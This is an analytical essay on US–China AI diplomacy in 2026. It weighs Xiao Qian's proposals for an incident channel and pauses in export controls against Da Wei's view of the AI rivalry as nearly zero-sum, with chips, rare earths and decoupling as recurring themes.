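The incident channel is close to what Xiao proposed, but there is no evidence that the governments got the idea from her, and other people were suggesting similar arrangements. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning, and American officials announced plans for an incident line before the September summit. The Track II dialogue that CISS runs with Brookings also worked on sorting AI risks into tiers at its November 2025 round in Dubai, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Yuyuan Tantian listed the same subject on the agenda for the official talks a year later. The account says it interviewed core participants in Track II talks, so the experts may have influenced the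 agenda, or at least the account's description of it.

### Would the talks and the channel work?

Official talks could turn into an exchange of grievances, as they did in Geneva in 2024. Holding the dialogue inside trade consultations makes this more likely, because the same senior officials are bargaining over tariffs. Xiao's technical group would move some of the work away from those officials. China seems to want this too, since Quartz reported in July that Beijing was seeking technical engagement instead of political talks.

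Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks are worth having because Washington learns about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This should reassure American sceptics, but it may make Beijing more guarded, since a delegation that expects the other side to collect intelligence will say less.

EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, which events would require an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes summarises, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, a government could still misread a technical event as an attack.

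Finding the right people to staff it will be hard. In the United States, the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency, the State Department, the Treasury and several others all have a role in AI policy, but none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or holding risk-reduction talks with China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Authority in China is similarly spread across many ministries and the armed forces. The planned military memorandum could add to the confusion, because it may be unclear which line to use for an AI failure that resembles an attack.

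Xiao could fairly reply that governments have to start somewhere and that named officials can settle the thresholds later. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis, which is a reason to open the line early and use it for small matters. But this only works if the contact points exist. One named office in each capital and a short list of events that always require a call would be more useful than another statement of principle.

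Some of these proposals look too modest. Xiao's lists are voluntary, and nothing in her plan slows the development of dangerous systems or penalises a government that hides an accident. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for failing to report. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to agree on "red lines" for AI in nuclear command systems, which would address a far more dangerous failure than any her measures cover.

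Other proposals would require a lot of the two governments. A government that reports a vulnerability in an AI system gives its rival a chance to exploit it before anyone has fixed it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder even that. The events of 2026 give more support to the criticism that the proposals are too demanding than to the criticism that they are too modest. There was no public sign that the governments held a second round of talks on schedule, so they are unlikely to agree soon on which cyberattacks to renounce.

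### Do talks need looser export controls?

Xiao asks governments to avoid new restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue", which is a much smaller request than repealing existing controls. But on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

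Bessent sees no conflict between the two policies. He said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, chip controls are themselves a safety measure, and pausing them for safety talks would make little sense. Xiao would presumably answer that Beijing will not discuss its weaknesses with a government that has just tightened chip controls, whatever its reasons.

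It is unclear whether disputes over technology prevent the two governments from cooperating on AI. Export controls helped derail the Geneva talks in 2024 but did not prevent that year's nuclear statement. In May 2026 the presidents agreed to start a dialogue during a dispute over sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed chip controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks only three days after the new rules.

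New restrictions evidently don't stop the presidents from making general declarations. The restrictions may do more damage to technical work, which depends on officials and scientists being willing to share information. That could explain the missing November round, but so could slow preparation, which is just as plausible because the ministry had offered no date in October, well before the new rules.

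Looser controls might also earn less goodwill from Beijing than Xiao hopes. Washington allows the sale of H200s to Chinese companies under licence, but Bessent said in November that they had ordered few because China is trying to build its own supply of chips. If he is right, Beijing does not see permission to buy more American chips as a large concession. Chinese laboratories may care more about access to computing power abroad, which the November rules restricted.

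Her request would also be awkward to carry out. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and if Washington had treated each as a dialogue and held back new restrictions for a month beforehand, the pauses would have covered about a third of the year. Officials who wanted a new rule would hurry to issue it before a pause began, and Beijing could delay a rule by proposing another meeting. A short pause tied only to the technical sessions would avoid most of these problems. Washington would also find it easier to accept if Beijing made a matching promise, such as not imposing new export controls on rare earths, the metals it restricted in 2025 in response to American tariffs.

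## How does Da Wei see the AI rivalry, and does he disagree with Xiao Qian?

Da Wei thinks China and the United States have little to negotiate over in the AI race itself, but that both would gain from keeping AI under control and out of the wrong hands. In a Yicai Global interview of 10 November 2026, *China-US Ties Prove More Resilient Than Expected, Tsinghua Scholar Says*, he called AI the most important issue between the two countries and described the rivalry as, "from a certain perspective", "almost a zero-sum game". He and Xiao largely agree on where the governments could cooperate, but they differ more on why the rivalry is so intense and what would ease it.

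Da has published much less on AI than Xiao has. His published views consist of little more than a few interview answers, CISS's summary of one onstage conversation, and passing remarks in essays on US–China relations as a whole. He is not among the five contributors to the volume on AI by Xiao and colleagues, which CISS published in June 2026. His journal article that spring was about "constructive strategic stability", the phrase Trump and Xi had just adopted to describe the US–China relationship, according to CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026).

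His forum appearances add little. At the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, he named technological advances as one source of uncertainty in relations between major powers, according to China-US Focus' *Stability Without Improvement*. The Delphi Forum lists him as a speaker, and CISS records that he attended a senior Track II dialogue in New York in February 2026.

### "Almost a zero-sum game"

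In a strictly zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no deal can leave both better off. That is why Da says the AI rivalry leaves little room for negotiation.

He had given part of his reasoning on 30 June, at a New York forum organised by Bloomberg and Shanghai's city government. CISS's *Da Wei Attends New York Forum of the Third Season of "Bund"* (2026) reports that he told Tom Orlik, Bloomberg's chief economist, that neither country wants the other to dominate AI, particularly artificial general intelligence. He also named AI as one of the most important indicators of whether the United States will remain as powerful as it is. If AI helps decide which country is stronger, each country loses relative power when the other takes the lead.

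But two countries that only fear being dominated could both live with rough parity. The contest becomes zero-sum when at least one of them insists on staying ahead, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does. Da told the forum that people in China broadly accept that their country is behind, but disagree about whether the gap is six months or a year and whether a temporary lead would be decisive. The second question matters more, because neither government could risk giving ground if a lead of a few months brought lasting military or economic control. If the follower could catch up without lasting harm, second place would be tolerable.

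Da summed up China's approach as "catch up as closely as possible while applying as broadly as possible". The second half means using China's manufacturing strength to deploy existing AI in factories and the wider economy, which can benefit a country even if it never takes the lead.

Some Americans also gain from Chinese progress. In July 2026 Washington threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies and to limit American developers' use of Chinese open models. *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？* (Li Yan, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American start-ups signed a letter of protest. Li, who works at Da's former think tank, CICIR, rejects zero-sum thinking about AI altogether. Da's description fits the contest between the governments better than the businesses that use AI.

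### Decoupling and the search for a balance

Da has long expected the two economies to partly separate. In *Does decoupling make sense?* (2019), Da ruled out a complete break but distinguished it from decoupling as a "strategic orientation", in which governments limit or reverse exchanges between their countries.

He developed the idea in *Strategic Decoupling and Its Implications for US-China Relations*, which Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies published in September 2025. He uses "strategic decoupling" to mean that each country plays a shrinking part in the other's long-term plans. Officials and the public may then come to accept a worsening relationship, which he calls psychological decoupling. One of his examples is the Chinese reaction when the White House eased restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025. Some Chinese commentators saw an attempt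 to make China dependent on American chips again and wanted the country to resist.

By November 2026 he believed the American mainstream had accepted that complete decoupling cost too much. He told Yicai Global that most of the decoupling that was going to happen had already happened, and that the economic ties that had survived the past eight years would probably last.

Da Wei thinks governments are looking for a new balance between efficiency and security. He was answering a question about supply chains and Europe's efforts to depend less on China. He caricatures the old model of globalisation as all efficiency and no security, but he thinks too much security becomes too expensive. He said he did not know the right proportions, and offered "70 percent development and 30 percent security, or something else" only as an illustration.

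The idea is less helpful for advanced chips. A government can weigh the cost of a more secure supply of furniture or solar panels, but an official who believes that a chip could help decide a war will accept almost any cost to keep it from a rival. Da seems to allow for this. In *America and China Can Have a Normal Relationship* (2025), he writes that neither country now accepts efficiency as a reason to depend on the other for advanced technology. He wants the two to separate more clearly the areas where their economies should interact from those where they should be independent.

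Da Wei thinks fear of retaliation helps maintain the balance. He calls this "mutually assured disruption", a phrase adapted from nuclear deterrence. China can disrupt American supply chains by withholding rare earths, so Washington has to limit its pressure on China. He told Phoenix Weekly in September 2026 that such a balance is temporary. If the United States solves its rare-earth problem, the contest may escalate again, and the outcome will depend on whether China has found new ways to retaliate.

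### How resilient are the ties?

Da counts four rounds of crisis and recovery in US–China relations since 2018. The first trade war ended in a partial deal in 2020, and the breakdown during the pandemic ended with a summit in Bali in 2022. Relations then recovered from the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 and from the tariffs of April 2025. He concludes that neither country can bear a complete collapse in relations.

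The events of 2026 partly support him. Washington was allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, with a 25 per cent fee (Babic and Wong, 2026). It had also left rivalry with Beijing out of its National Security Strategy and National Defense Strategy, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*. Trump and Xi also kept meeting.

But his prediction that the surviving ties would last held up much less well that year, as decoupling continued, at least in AI. The restrictions on Chinese power inverters and Alibaba's ban on Claude both date from 2026, and the Trump administration reportedly considered banning Chinese models outright, according to Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). The November chip rules came six days after Da's interview appeared.

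In a March interview, published in translation by Pekingnology as *China does not want America's job* (2026), Da pointed out that restrictions are hard to reverse once a government has imposed them, and that the Biden administration had kept and intensified Trump's first tariffs. The presidents can therefore end a crisis without restoring the trade it cut off. After several such crises, they may be talking regularly while their countries' technology industries have less and less to do with each other.

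The current calm may also depend on Trump. Da considers Trump's view of China relatively neutral and expects it to stay that way during his term. The analyst Yun Sun expects a hawkish backlash after Trump, according to the summary of her essay in RealClearPolitics' *China Is Preparing for the End of Detente* (2026). Da could reply that two of the four recoveries he counts took place under Biden, though neither stopped Washington from tightening its chip controls.

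### Where he and Xiao disagree

Xiao urges both countries not to treat AI as a zero-sum race, while Da says that much of the competition is nearly zero-sum. They differ mostly because she is giving advice and he is describing what he sees. Xiao doesn't deny the rivalry. In May 2026 she warned against discussing AI "only" in terms of technological rivalry, and in March she wrote that relations over AI were "once not inherently zero-sum" but had changed markedly. Da also advised the two countries in 2025 to avoid "zero-sum confrontation", and before the 2024 American election he recorded a Stimson Center podcast called *US-China Relations is Not a Zero-Sum Game*.

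Xiao and Da disagree about the causes of the rivalry. Xiao thinks talk of a race helps to create one, because it changes how officials, companies and the public in both countries understand the relationship. Xiao (2026), in *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance*, adds that no country can control AI alone, since it depends on global supply chains, research and the movement of talent. Da puts more weight on structural change, above all the failure of the old model of globalisation. He agrees that a change in narratives would help but doesn't expect it to be enough.

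They also propose different remedies. Xiao wants the governments to reassure each other through predictable behaviour and technical contact. Da said in March that stability cannot depend on American goodwill. He thinks China must become strong enough economically and technologically to convince Washington that the United States "cannot secure overwhelming superiority". Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) describes Beijing's priorities similarly.

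The two remedies can work against each other. If Chinese laboratories close the gap, Washington may accept coexistence, as Da hopes, or it may become alarmed and impose more restrictions, as Xiao's security dilemma would predict. The response to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fits Xiao's account better. Xiao says its release shocked Silicon Valley and intensified the argument in Washington over distillation, after which Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

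Da's best evidence is rare earths, where China's ability to retaliate made Washington more cautious. But rare earths are useful in bargaining because Beijing can withhold them and then offer to resume supply. A better Chinese AI model alarms Washington but gives Beijing nothing comparable to bargain with.

Da is also more willing to criticise Chinese policy. Xiao accuses Washington of securitisation, while Da hopes that a more confident Beijing will securitise less too. In his 2025 article he writes that the weaker power in a great-power rivalry is often ruined by its own fearful policymaking rather than by pressure from the stronger one. He has also asked Beijing to reconsider whether Washington intends to thwart China's rise, and has suggested that China hold fewer military exercises around Taiwan if the United States formally opposes the island's independence.

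Da's frankness doesn't necessarily mean that he disagrees with his government. In September 2026 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Beijing, which once rejected the term "strategic competition", was now more confident about managing that competition. A former head of China analysis at the CIA suggested that Beijing had probably approved the essay, according to Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026). That is a guess, but it's a reason not to treat the differences between Da and Xiao as a split within the Chinese government.

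### Chips and safety at the negotiating table

If Da is right about the rivalry, Beijing has little chance of winning looser chip controls through goodwill. It would have to offer Washington something in return or pressure it, probably with rare earths. The two governments could meanwhile discuss safety without first settling their dispute over chips. Xiao thinks safety and chips are harder to separate, so she asks for a pause in new restrictions before talks.

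In November Da made the separation sound fairly easy. He named two dangers that threaten both countries, AI that escapes control and malicious use by companies, terrorists or individuals, and expected negotiations to focus increasingly on such shared concerns. He had been gloomier in September, when he told Phoenix Weekly, as Xi arrived in Washington, that the AI dialogue had produced no substantive results. He said detailed negotiations on loss of control would be difficult and would require both sides to overcome zero-sum thinking.

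The governments agreed on the AI incident channel later that week, which may have improved his mood. The two statements are also compatible, because governments can share an interest and still struggle to agree. For example, if American officials explain how they test a model for dangerous abilities, they may reveal what the model can do. A joint slowdown would help whichever country is behind. The rivalry that Da considers nearly zero-sum therefore affects safety talks too, and Xiao has good reason to worry about the political climate around them.

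Da also sees practical obstacles. He said nobody has a mature plan for verifying human control over nuclear launch systems, and Chinese and American experts define even "frontier large model" differently. Like Xiao, he expects fewer obstacles on protecting young people. He adds fighting AI-generated child sexual abuse material as another easier issue, but puts both on a different level from national security.

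Da's first priority would be more contact between the two armed forces, which he calls the foundation of strategic stability and which Xiao's September plan leaves out. He also blames slow progress on the way Trump governs. He says officials in Washington do little until the president instructs them, which delays setting up regular dialogues. This could help explain why no separate November round of AI talks was announced. Neither greater trust nor looser chip controls would fix this problem.
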